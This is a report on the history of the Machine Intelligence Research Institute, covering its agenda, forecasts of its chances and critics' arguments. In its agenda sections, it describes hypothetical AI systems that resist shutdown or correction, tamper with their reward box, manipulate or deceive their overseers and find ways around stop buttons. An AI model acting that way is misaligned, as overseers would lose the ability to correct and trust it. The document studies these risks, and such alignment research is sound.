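# Estimating the odds that a small team solves alignment theory: the record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

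## What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to solve, and what would count as success

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks from artificial intelligence more capable than humans. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, names Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the founders. The institute took its present name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University, a separate organisation that had just bought its annual conference.

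For most of its history, the institute's staff worked on the question of how to build a smarter-than-human AI system that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. This is the alignment problem, and a general answer to it is an alignment theory.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* why they expected trouble by default. An artificial system lacks humans' evolved sense of fairness and compassion, as well as their evolved lust for power. But almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes the goal. In their example, a system with the goal of curing cancer steals resources, covers the land with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. It may well be clever enough to work out that its programmers wanted none of this, but knowing that does not make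 it care, just as people use contraceptives despite knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

### The phases

MIRI did not begin with this problem, and it no longer puts most of its effort there.

| Years | Main effort | Background to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible | The institute assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
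| From about 2003 | Alignment, then under the name "Friendly AI" | Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was wrong |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Community building | Yearly Singularity Summits began in 2006 |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations | A first research workshop in November 2012, a written agenda in December 2014 |
| 2017 to 2020 | The 2017 programme, heavy on software and mostly unpublished | New ideas from three senior researchers |
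| 2021 to 2022 | Regrouping | MIRI's leaders said in December 2020 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed" |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications first, research second | Less hope of a technical solution in time, more hope of persuading the public |

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on how an idealised reasoner should handle logic, decisions, self-reference and being part of its own environment. MIRI turned towards this work around the start of 2013. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", meaning that the community of supporters had grown large enough to supply researchers. Two months later, MIRI (2013) said its new website reflected its shift away from "movement-building". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research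 Institute*, a secondary chronology, also dates the change to 2013.

MIRI's first workshop lasted eight days and had four participants. Only Yudkowsky came from the institute; MIRI (2013) listed the others as Paul Christiano from the University of California at Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google. By July 2015 the research team had three people. If a small team means roughly five to thirty researchers on one shared programme, MIRI was then too small to count as one.

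Counting MIRI's attempt from 2000 therefore overstates its size. Although the Singularity Institute claimed more than thirty research papers by the end of 2012, theory was the organisation's main business only from 2013 to 2020. In the early part of that period, it put in perhaps three researcher-years a year (a researcher-year is one person working full time for twelve months).

### Why theory came first

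MIRI's staff thought that the usual approach in AI, which is to build systems, test them and fix what goes wrong, would fail for a system smarter than its testers. They liked to illustrate this with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One of the designs left out the capacitors that any human designer would have used and turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI (2015) pointed out that tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. Before anyone switched on a system that could do catastrophic damage, MIRI wanted an explanation of why it would behave well.

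MIRI also thought that such an explanation was not yet possible even in principle, and used a thought experiment to show this. Suppose a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and some robotic factories, had the very simple goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody knows what program the computer should run to achieve that goal.

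Comparing the diamond problem with one that brute force can solve shows why it is hard. Suppose an indestructible box gives out scores. A big enough computer can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that don't match its observations, and take the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. It needs only the predicted scores, so it doesn't have to interpret the programs themselves. (If the box is destructible, the best plan is probably to break it open and alter it so that it always gives the top score, which is a simple example of the alignment problem.) Diamond comes with no score, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

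MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, and used chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the results. No practical program can search the whole tree, but practical programs approximate that search, and someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started to write a chess program.

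One step in this reasoning, which MIRI itself called controversial, is the claim that answers to such idealised questions will help with whatever kind of AI people eventually build. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that applications have often come before theory and that early work might be irrelevant, but they thought the stakes justified the risk. MIRI also noted that forty-six years passed between Shannon's chess paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. With the same delay, a solution in principle found in 2015 would have reached practice in 2061. One case is weak evidence of how long the delay would be, but a correct theory can still be decades away from any use.

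### The problems on the 2014 agenda

MIRI published its research agenda on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each problem family. The agenda's original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*; in 2016 MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the front to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. Soares and Fallenstein included a problem only if researchers could make progress on it immediately, few others were working on it, it bore specifically on alignment, and it would be unsafe to leave to an AI system.

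Four of the six families concern the design of an agent that can be relied on to pursue any goal at all.

Research on realistic world-models covers the diamond problem and related problems. The best existing theory of learning from observation, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, treats the learner as outside the world, observing it through a narrow channel. But a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to model. The research asks what it means for such a system to learn well and how it can locate the things its goal refers to.

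Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. One method is to work out what would happen under each action and pick the best result, but a deterministic program will take only one of its actions, so what "would happen" under the others needs a definition. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy will certainly make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own, which leads to betrayal. A further question is what the program should do if the copy matches its choice only 98% of the time.

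Logical uncertainty, illustrated by a worked example below, is about reasoning with limited time to think. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns a system that designs a smarter successor. The designer cannot check the successor by predicting everything it will do, since a designer able to do that would already be as smart. It could instead try to argue that the successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, which blocks the simplest version of that argument.

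The fifth family is error tolerance, or corrigibility, which means building a system that accepts correction even though its goals, as written, give it reasons to resist. In the toy version, the system should shut down when someone presses a button, and should neither prevent the press nor bring it about. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would be enough, because they expected a clever system to find behaviour that deceives people without meeting the technical definition of deception.

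The last problem is value learning. Nobody can write out everything that people care about, so the system has to learn it from examples, which can mislead. A system trained on scenes of happy people labeled "good" may learn the goal of making large numbers of smiling animatronic dolls. To avoid such mistakes, it would have to identify what its examples leave ambiguous and ask about it.

The document names fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one (what to do when unsure what is right). It describes near-term progress on them as likely and full solutions as less certain.

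### One problem up close

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them, but that answer is not allowed under standard probability theory.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explained why. One of the laws of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same law makes the probability zero. The theory describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of everything it knows, and it gives no guidance for one who needs more time.

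"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in the statement "the nth digit of pi is a 7" pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices, while a slow theorem-proving process settles one question after another. The reasoner passes the test if no trading strategy that can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking a limited sum. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the computation needed for each day's trades doesn't grow too fast as the days go by.

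If the reasoner kept pricing every such share at 50 cents, a trader could sell it one for each new digit, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 40 cents a share forever. So the price for late digits has to settle near 10 cents, provided there is no fast way to predict them.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can pass this test, and that many other desirable properties follow from passing it. They also called it a partial and impractical solution. The algorithm wastes computing power, it has no method for choosing which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do not cover the 87,653rd digit in particular.

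### Four outcomes

Did MIRI succeed, then, at least here? That depends on which of four things one was waiting for.

1. *A formal result on one subproblem.* This is a theorem or an algorithm that answers part of one of the agenda's questions. Any competent mathematician can check it.
2. *Deconfusion that lets others state the problem precisely.* People outside the team can say exactly what an aligned system would have to do, and can work on it without the team's help.
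3. *A sufficient theory.* The alignment theory is complete enough that a competent developer could build a safe system from it.
4. *A sufficient theory in time and in use.* The theory arrives before anyone builds a dangerous system without it, and the people who build the first very powerful systems apply it.

In MIRI's research update of November 2018, Nate Soares, co-author of the agenda and by then executive director, explained the institute's term "deconfusion" as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. In 1700 the best mathematicians could not coherently explain what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", but a student today can, because Georg Cantor and others worked out the concepts. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about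 words such as "optimization" and "aiming" when they applied them to AI.

The event to forecast is a sufficient theory from a small team. A formal result is too easy a target, since a team can pile up theorems and never get near a theory. Use in time is too hard a target to serve as a test of theorists, because it depends on rival developers, governments and the speed of AI progress. It is, however, what most people ultimately care about, and the two connect by multiplication:

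P(in time and in use) = P(sufficient theory) × P(in time, given the theory) × P(in use, given that it is in time)

With invented figures of 5%, 40% and 50%, the product is 1%. Two people who agree on all three figures can seem to disagree by a factor of five if one means the 5% and the other means the 1%.

A theory could be sufficient without settling every question about what an AI should ultimately want. Soares wrote in 2018 that some colleagues hoped to find a way to start on the whole list of basic alignment issues. He specified that he meant the requirements for getting a system to perform limited tasks, which is a less demanding goal than making one fit to run the world unsupervised.

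Logical induction is a formal result and a partial success as deconfusion. Soares wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and that now somebody could. He was much less optimistic about the whole problem. In the same text he wrote that "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that MIRI was still confused about how to name this one. MIRI did not yet have a sufficient theory, so developers had nothing to use. Supporters and critics can therefore both cite the paper accurately and still disagree about whether MIRI succeeded.

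### A target that moved

MIRI describes its aim more broadly in some places than in others. In 2015 it said its mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, which requires the theory to be ready in time and people to use it. MIRI acknowledged that working out how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it, but it called that a problem of global coordination and did not focus on it. Even successful research therefore could not accomplish MIRI's mission on its own.

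The 2014 agenda is far less ambitious. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that foundational work would make it "easier" to develop aligned systems, and a few good formal results could achieve that. Three months later, in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) described the same problems as ones that "must be solved" before anyone can build such a system. By that standard, partial results would not be enough. EA Forum's page quotes another mission, developing "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI systems, which is again close to the least ambitious version of the goal. In 2018 the goal was deconfusion, which meant resolving enough confusion for humanity to think clearly about AI risk before catastrophe became possible. Soares described this as the goal MIRI had held "for many years".

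These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since work can be necessary for a safe system and also make one easier to build. But they describe different goals with very different odds of success, and a forecaster who scores each result against whatever MIRI was promising at the time will judge its record more favorably than one who scores every result against the same goal.

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein divided a formal understanding into two parts: knowing precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve, and knowing why a given practical system will solve it. They wrote that the second part has to wait until there are practical designs for smarter-than-human systems. A sufficient theory needs both parts, so by their own account, work on the agenda in 2014 could produce a precise statement of the problem and some tools, but not yet the sufficient theory whose odds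 this report estimates.

### Terms for turning a record into odds

In 2015 MIRI made a rough forecast of its own, arguing that people who try to lay the foundations of a new field have often succeeded. Its examples were Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Claude Shannon on chess. Such a list is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. That probability is the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurred. MIRI's list can't yield a useful base rate because it includes only successes. If there had also been seventeen failed attempts, a number made up for illustration, the base rate would be 15%.

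An outside view is an estimate made from base rates, and an inside view is one made from the details of the case, such as whether the diamond problem looks solvable to someone who understands it.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival, and so how far the observation should shift the starting odds. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of reaching a sufficient theory, which is odds of 1 to 19, and it then publishes a good theorem. If 90% of teams that will succeed would publish a similar theorem, and 60% of teams that will fail would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. The estimate rises only slightly because most failing teams would also have published such a theorem.

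## Collecting the early forecasts, 2000 to 2016

MIRI's staff wrote a great deal about their plans between 2000 and 2016 but rarely attached a probability to an event, so it is hard to check how well they judged their own chances.

Scoring a forecast later requires its date, its speaker, the event, any conditions or deadline, and a number or the wording closest to one. The event should be one that both a supporter and a critic of MIRI would recognise if it happened. The date matters because people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were, and the speaker matters because MIRI's staff disagreed with one another.

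The institute's founding mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a system whose goals are good for humanity. The date, the speaker and the event are all clear, but the founders gave no deadline and no probability. It would be a mistake to supply a probability for them, such as 50%, and then mark the institute down for missing it, because people often attempt things they expect to fail at.

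Many later statements are expressions of hope or arguments for trying. Someone who would be "thrilled" by a result wants it but may not expect it. Someone who argues that a problem is important and that nobody else is working on it has given a reason to work on it that might still be good if the odds of solving it were 1 in 100.

The table lists the main statements, which come from MIRI's plans and fundraising appeals and from two arguments with critics in 2013. One was a discussion that October, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). The other was a thread on the forum LessWrong, Peter Hurford's *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013).

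| Date | Speaker | Event | Conditions or deadline | Number or nearest words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | It creates a Friendly AI | None | None | Intention |
| By 2011 | Yudkowsky | He works out how to build a Friendly AI, then builds it | None | "'Someone' is us" | Intention |
| 2011 | Singularity Institute | It solves open problems in Friendly AI theory | None | None | Plan |
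| Early 2013 | MIRI | It builds a smarter-than-human AI itself | Only "as necessary" | None | Conditional intention |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky, according to Hurford | MIRI succeeds | None | "Medium" | Probability in words |
| 2013 | Furcas, a forum commenter | MIRI turns out to have been valuable | Given a good long-term future | More than 10%, maybe 50% | Probability |
| 2013 | Carl Shulman, MIRI research fellow | MIRI's existence averts an existential catastrophe | None | Less than 10% | Probability |
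| Undated | A forum commenter | Nobody ever solves Friendly AI | With early research; without it | About 95%; about 97% | Probability |
| October 2013 | Yudkowsky | Nobody is working on how an AI should arrive at the right values | In 30 years' time | "I believe" | Forecast without a number |
| 2015 | Soares | Serious progress on any of five big open problems | Within five years | "Thrilled" | Hope |
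| 2015 | Soares | A theory of an ideal reasoner that is part of its world | By 2020 | "Very ambitious" | Goal |
| October 2016 | Soares | The first general AI designs are easy to align | Through MIRI's work | Higher than 1% | Probability |

Only four of the twelve entries have a number. Two of those four came from people working at MIRI, and none has a deadline.

### Who was supposed to build it

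Yudkowsky described the original plan most bluntly in a video that was online by 2011. He said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He said somebody had to do it, and that "'Someone' is us".

In its strategic plan of the same year, the institute listed three strategies: solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and improving itself as an organisation. Success at the last two is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of progress on the theory, because an institute can recruit well and manage its finances without solving any of the open problems.

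As MIRI turned to mathematics in early 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed on a compromise mission statement. Its broad aim, which MIRI still stated in 2015, was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build such a system itself only "as necessary". In June 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that he hoped building one would not be necessary. He added that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or some functional equivalent, as the builder.

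MIRI could claim success much more easily under its 2013 mission than under its founding one. If another group had built a safe AI with some help from MIRI's papers, MIRI would have failed at its founding mission but arguably achieved the 2013 one.

In the October 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it". He wanted people who could map out all the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and enough money to pay them. He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he had never been very hopeful about approaching a random AI project thirty years later and giving it results to make its system safe. The builders would need to have worked from the start with far more concern for safety than he saw in any existing project.

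So Yudkowsky thought the chance that developers would use a theory depended heavily on who the developers were. A forecaster who gives MIRI a 5% chance of producing a sufficient theory, and then assumes that any competent company would adopt it, is more optimistic about adoption than he was.

Muehlhauser had other reasons for the turn to mathematics. He expected some strategic insights to come only from attempting the technical work, and he thought technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and more attention from academics. These reasons could all hold even if nobody ever finished the theory, so a forecaster can learn little from them about the odds.

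### "Medium probability of success"

Hurford was comparing MIRI with other places to donate. He wrote that "people like Eliezer Yudkowsky" had argued that MIRI had a medium probability of success, and he linked to five examples. He asked what the estimate was based on and how MIRI defined success.

Yudkowsky replied that success most obviously meant "actually constructing an FAI" (a Friendly AI), which is more demanding than producing a sufficient theory. He also said that he would not count his life wasted if others reused MIRI's work after the institute had closed. The estimate rested mainly on the fact that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work, or to care enough to do it. He wrote that "this is not a well-tugged rope", because it is hard to add much when many people are already pulling.

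The commenter Furcas still expected progress but not success, because MIRI had one chance to get the problem right and was racing people who had the easier problem of building an AI, Friendly or not. Being 80% of the way there would not help if everyone died first. Furcas was right that the rope argument doesn't justify an estimate of "medium". If nobody else is trying, a small team might raise the chance of a solution from zero to 1%. Funding that team could be the best use of a donor's money even though it would probably fail.

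Furcas's own estimate, "more than 10%" and maybe 50%, was the probability that MIRI will have been valuable if the long-term future goes well. If the chance of a good future were 5%, for example, the chance of a good future in which MIRI was valuable would be between 0.5% and 2.5%.

Even so, Shulman thought the figure far too high, although he was a research fellow at MIRI. The copy of Hurford's thread with commenters' names shows that he believed MIRI's existence had reduced the expected risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or something comparably permanent), but by less than ten percentage points. He didn't regard this as a reason to stop. He pointed out that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines won't invent one, and that governments had spent more than $100 million tracking asteroids when the yearly risk from the largest was around 1 in 100 million.

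When pressed on why he thought the odds were not low, Yudkowsky said that sometimes the impossible can be done and that he did not know how to estimate the probability of doing it. "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded," he said. That may be a healthy attitude for a researcher, but it gives outsiders no forecast to score, especially if the research fails.

In October 2016 Hurford asked MIRI again, and Soares gave the clearest account of the phrase. He thought it came from old LessWrong discussions of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment. If a large enough reward outweighs any improbability, one should pay, which seems absurd. Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to support MIRI on that kind of reasoning. According to Soares, Yudkowsky was contrasting tiny probabilities, like those of winning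 a lottery, with ones that matter for strategy, "like 1% or 10%". Soares was happy to call the second kind "medium" when discussing lotteries and "small" otherwise.

So "medium" could mean 1%, which few readers would guess. Soares then said that MIRI's odds of getting the first general AI designs to be easy to align were not "stellar", though he felt comfortable putting them above 1%. He thought humanity as a whole had a fairly low chance of success, with wide error bars.

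Soares's floor of 1% and Shulman's ceiling of 10% do not support an estimate of about 5% for MIRI's staff as a whole, because the two forecasts were made three years apart and were about different events. MIRI could have averted a catastrophe in Shulman's sense without any theory, by alerting a company to the danger, and it could have produced a sufficient theory that nobody used. The figures do show that not everyone at MIRI in these years thought the plan would probably work.

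### Whether an outsider could have estimated the odds

Shulman and Yudkowsky then argued about whether base rates are useful for attempts like this. Yudkowsky, with some irony, called his approach "heroic epistemology". He thought people used reference classes mainly to tell others they were not entitled to try something hard, and that the same rules would have excluded Apple and Google. He favored attacking the hardest part of the problem directly, because doing so teaches people enough to take opportunities nobody could have foreseen.

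Eliezer Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was his own Harry Potter fan fiction. Few people would have predicted that he would write the most popular one on the internet and use it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Shulman asked when Yudkowsky had predicted it, since he remembered no such claim until demand for the story was already clear. He also listed projects that had come to nothing, including commercial software and an early plan to build an AI, though not a Friendly one, before the nanotechnology wars expected in 2015. He said that one of several attempts to reach a wider audience had worked. Shulman also remembered Yudkowsky defending his confidence by saying he needed it in order to work. Yudkowsky flatly denied this, so the remark can't be used as evidence of what MIRI believed.

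Shulman denied that using base rates means treating everyone alike. Before Facebook existed, he had thought Mark Zuckerberg had more entrepreneurial potential than anyone else he knew. He thought data on founders and the judgment of leading investors would have suggested that early Apple had a medium chance of doing well and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. Those odds were good enough for young people willing to take a risk.

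He thought success at Friendly AI was much harder to predict with confidence, because the same team would have to make many major discoveries before anyone else built a powerful AI. He could believe that a young scientist was a good prospect for one Nobel-worthy discovery, but nobody had ever made ten. If a team has an even chance at each of ten independent discoveries, its chance of making all ten is about 1 in 1,000.

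Yudkowsky then asked what he would have to achieve to change Shulman's mind. Shulman said it would take two advances by a small MIRI team, each as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a mathematical way of representing cause and effect that became a standard tool in AI. Yudkowsky objected that one should already count, because you can't say your view strongly rules out an event and then barely change that view when the event happens.

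Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose that half of the teams that will succeed make one giant advance first, and that only 1% of the teams that will fail make one. The likelihood ratio is 50. If the starting probability is 1%, a giant advance raises it to about 34%. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000, the same advance raises it to about 0.5%. Yudkowsky was right that the advance should count for a lot, but how hopeful anyone should be afterward depends on the starting probability, which is what they disagreed about.

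### Objections to the plan

Other critics objected to solving the theory first. In a long 2012 critique of the institute, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the user. In the October 2013 discussion, he argued that the philosophical problems would need solving, but that researchers would have much better tools once they had more advanced AI to experiment on. He preferred a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI" to pure theory.

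Yudkowsky answered that people who planned to keep humans in charge had not said how they would do it, and that a powerful system would manipulate those humans. He thought an AI without goals of its own might be possible but would take fifty more years of work than a Friendly AI. He expected people to build advanced AI with the AI's own help, and he did not see how a system without goals could help design itself. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the same discussion that automated tools might make up for that disadvantage, and that people could test them piece by piece.

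They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky trusted statistics as long as conditions stayed the same, so after a thousand safe draws from a barrel, he would trust the next one to be safe. He did not trust them across a large increase in intelligence. In his example, which was close to the smiling dolls of the 2014 agenda, an AI makes people happy only until it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly. Its goal stays the same throughout, but the programmers never knew what it was. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that such a brittle system would probably have failed at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous.

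Shulman made a related argument in the LessWrong thread. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build the AI in less than fifty years, then 100 to 500 AI systems that were not much smarter than people, but ran 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in under a month. The speed alone would cut fifty years to about fifteen days. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the institute's plan, replied that a system might be very good at optimising and still incapable of the philosophy involved. Shulman thought that people could give such systems small problems whose answers are easier to check, such as proving a lemma.

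Even if one doubts the figures, an easier problem would have improved everyone else's chance of solving it as well as MIRI's. For MIRI to make the difference, the problem had to be easy enough for a few dozen people to solve, but too hard for the rest of the world and its machines, or too neglected by them.

An earlier forum critic, writing when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, put the choice between routes into symbols. Let W be winning the race to a powerful AI, G a good outcome, F the route of formalising Friendliness first and O the best other route. Then one should compare

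P(W given F) × P(G given W and F) with P(W given O) × P(G given W and O)

The critic thought that the formal route was many orders of magnitude less likely to win the race than the other route, and that the other route had at least a 1% chance of a good outcome if it won. Even if the formal route guaranteed a good outcome whenever it won, it would need at least a hundredth of the other route's chance of winning to match the other route's odds of a good outcome, and the critic did not think it had that. The institute's defenders disputed the 1%, saying that a system with goals would find ways around stop buttons and any other safeguards its makers devised.

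Dai had argued against the plan since 2004, and his case is the most relevant to the odds of a small team. He put Yudkowsky in the reference class of philosophers who think they have found the right answer to a philosophical problem, virtually all of whom turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete. He also thought that the team could not start on many problems specific to Friendliness until it was most of the way to building a general AI. By then the team would have dangerous knowledge and still have a long way to go, and someone could steal or leak its results. Gathering 10 to 50 of the world's best people might also set off a race, and a smaller team would have fewer people to notice a fatal mistake.

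Apart from the low chance of success, Dai thought that MIRI's research at the time, on decision theory and logical uncertainty, could help others build unsafe AI sooner. He preferred work on consciousness, ethics and the nature of philosophical reasoning, which seemed less likely to have that effect. He also favoured enhancing human intelligence and publicising the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky was "really unconvinced" that MIRI's work could do net harm. He wrote that results that might speed up AI should mostly stay private, and that he saw no plausible way for a planet to survive without something like MIRI.

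A different forum commenter, replying to Dai's worry about speeding up AI, gave the table's figures of 95% and 97%. From memory, the commenter put the risk of never solving Friendly AI at about 95% if people researched it before scientists could run copies of human brains on computers, and about 97% if they did not. Early research would raise the chance of a solution from about 3% to about 5%. That is a large relative gain, but the research would do more harm than good if it added more than two percentage points of risk in some other way. The figures cover everyone who might ever work on the problem, so they are not a forecast for MIRI.

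In late 2025 Dai returned to the subject and argued that the plan of about 2013 was poor even given what people knew at the time, because a small team trying to build a world-changing AI would face safety problems it could not see. One researcher replied that such a plan had existed around 2004, give or take three years, but that by the time they joined the field they were thinking about a more limited AI for particular tasks. Since people who knew MIRI well can still disagree about what it was trying to build in a given year, anyone scoring these years has to state which event the score refers to.

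### Goals with dates, 2015 and 2016

Statements became easier to check once Soares ran the institute. In 2015 he named five big open problems, including reasoning under logical uncertainty and locating the things a goal refers to, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The following year he counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, maybe three. He had set a clear deadline, but he left "serious progress" vague and judged it himself.

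Soares also set MIRI a more precise target, a "fully naturalized" AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a theoretical agent that, much like the computer with the indestructible box, works from outside the world it studies. A fully naturalized version would be part of its world. Specialists could probably agree on whether MIRI had met this target. Soares called it very ambitious and gave no probability of meeting it, so missing it would not show that he had been overconfident.

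MIRI did make forecasts about money that could clearly be proved wrong. In September 2016 it set out to raise $750,000 by the end of October, and Soares wrote that he felt "reasonably good" about reaching the target but that it was not a sure thing. Donors gave $589,248 by the deadline and the rest by late December.

Of the forecasts about MIRI's research in this period, the easiest to score came from a bet. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published a critical review of that research in 2016. Gregory Lewis, who found the criticisms worrying, bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would not be more favourable. The next review was more favourable, and Lewis paid the money to MIRI, the charity Shulman chose.

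## Judging research that was not published, 2017 to 2020

Lewis and Shulman could settle their bet because Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research a second time. From 2017, reviewers had much less to read because MIRI put the largest share of its effort into work whose technical details it kept private. Anyone judging that work has to rely on statements from MIRI's staff, a few forecasts that outsiders can check, and inferences from the absence of results.

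### What outsiders know about the 2017 programme

MIRI's senior staff changed direction after deciding that general AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they pointed to AlphaGo, a Go program that within months went from losing to human professionals to dominating the best of them, without any large new idea. On average, the research staff thought general AI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. The senior staff called the new work "very preliminary and exploratory", said it would stay out of public view until at least late 2017, and promised to reassess it in the autumn.

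The ideas behind the unpublished research came from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had started working on a predecessor to this research around 2015. Soares gave the fullest public description in his November 2018 research update.

The most ambitious goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent measures how wrong a network's answers are and adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce the error. It works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody designs the result, so it is hard to tell what the finished system is aiming at. Soares wanted an equally general method, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct it. He didn't require it to be as fast or as easy to use, and he warned that it would not be sorting photographs of cats anytime soon.

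MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that a person could inspect and recognise as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. It ran software experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any people had put on a computer before.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematics. Haskell gives every piece of data a type and rejects programs whose types don't match. Soares advertised this to potential recruits as a source of clear feedback, since code either passes the type check or doesn't. He also thought the new work could make use of good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. One example he gave of a question the research might help answer was whether one can put a reliable upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an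 optimiser.

In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) explained more fully how the work was meant to help, working backwards from a good long-term future to what had to happen first. The developers of the first general AI would need to be able to explain what all the powerful computation in their system was doing, much as the makers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen holes. MIRI did not expect them to manage this with most designs unless they had years to spare, so it wanted to steer them early towards designs that people could understand.

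None of this is enough for an outsider to judge the research, whereas any mathematician could check the proofs behind logical induction. Soares acknowledged the difficulty, writing that one had to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

### Why MIRI kept the work private

In 2017 MIRI gave two main reasons for secrecy. A result might help somebody build general AI sooner, which would leave less time for alignment, and researchers would think better if they did not have to weigh that risk every time they had an idea. In a footnote, MIRI also mentioned the time it takes to write papers, but said that the benefits often outweighed it.

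By November 2018 MIRI had extended this precaution from one set of projects to most of its research, under a policy called "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

Soares explained the danger of publishing with two analogies. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, to show how big the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster. If alignment theory turned out to be like that, Soares thought MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. But it might be more like probability theory. Someone can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, yet the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind of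 insight they had, so he favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

Soares thought that worrying about which ideas were safe to share was already slowing the research down. Staff reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares argued that if researchers allow themselves only ideas that are certainly safe to share, they cut off a large part of the search, perhaps including most of the deep ideas.

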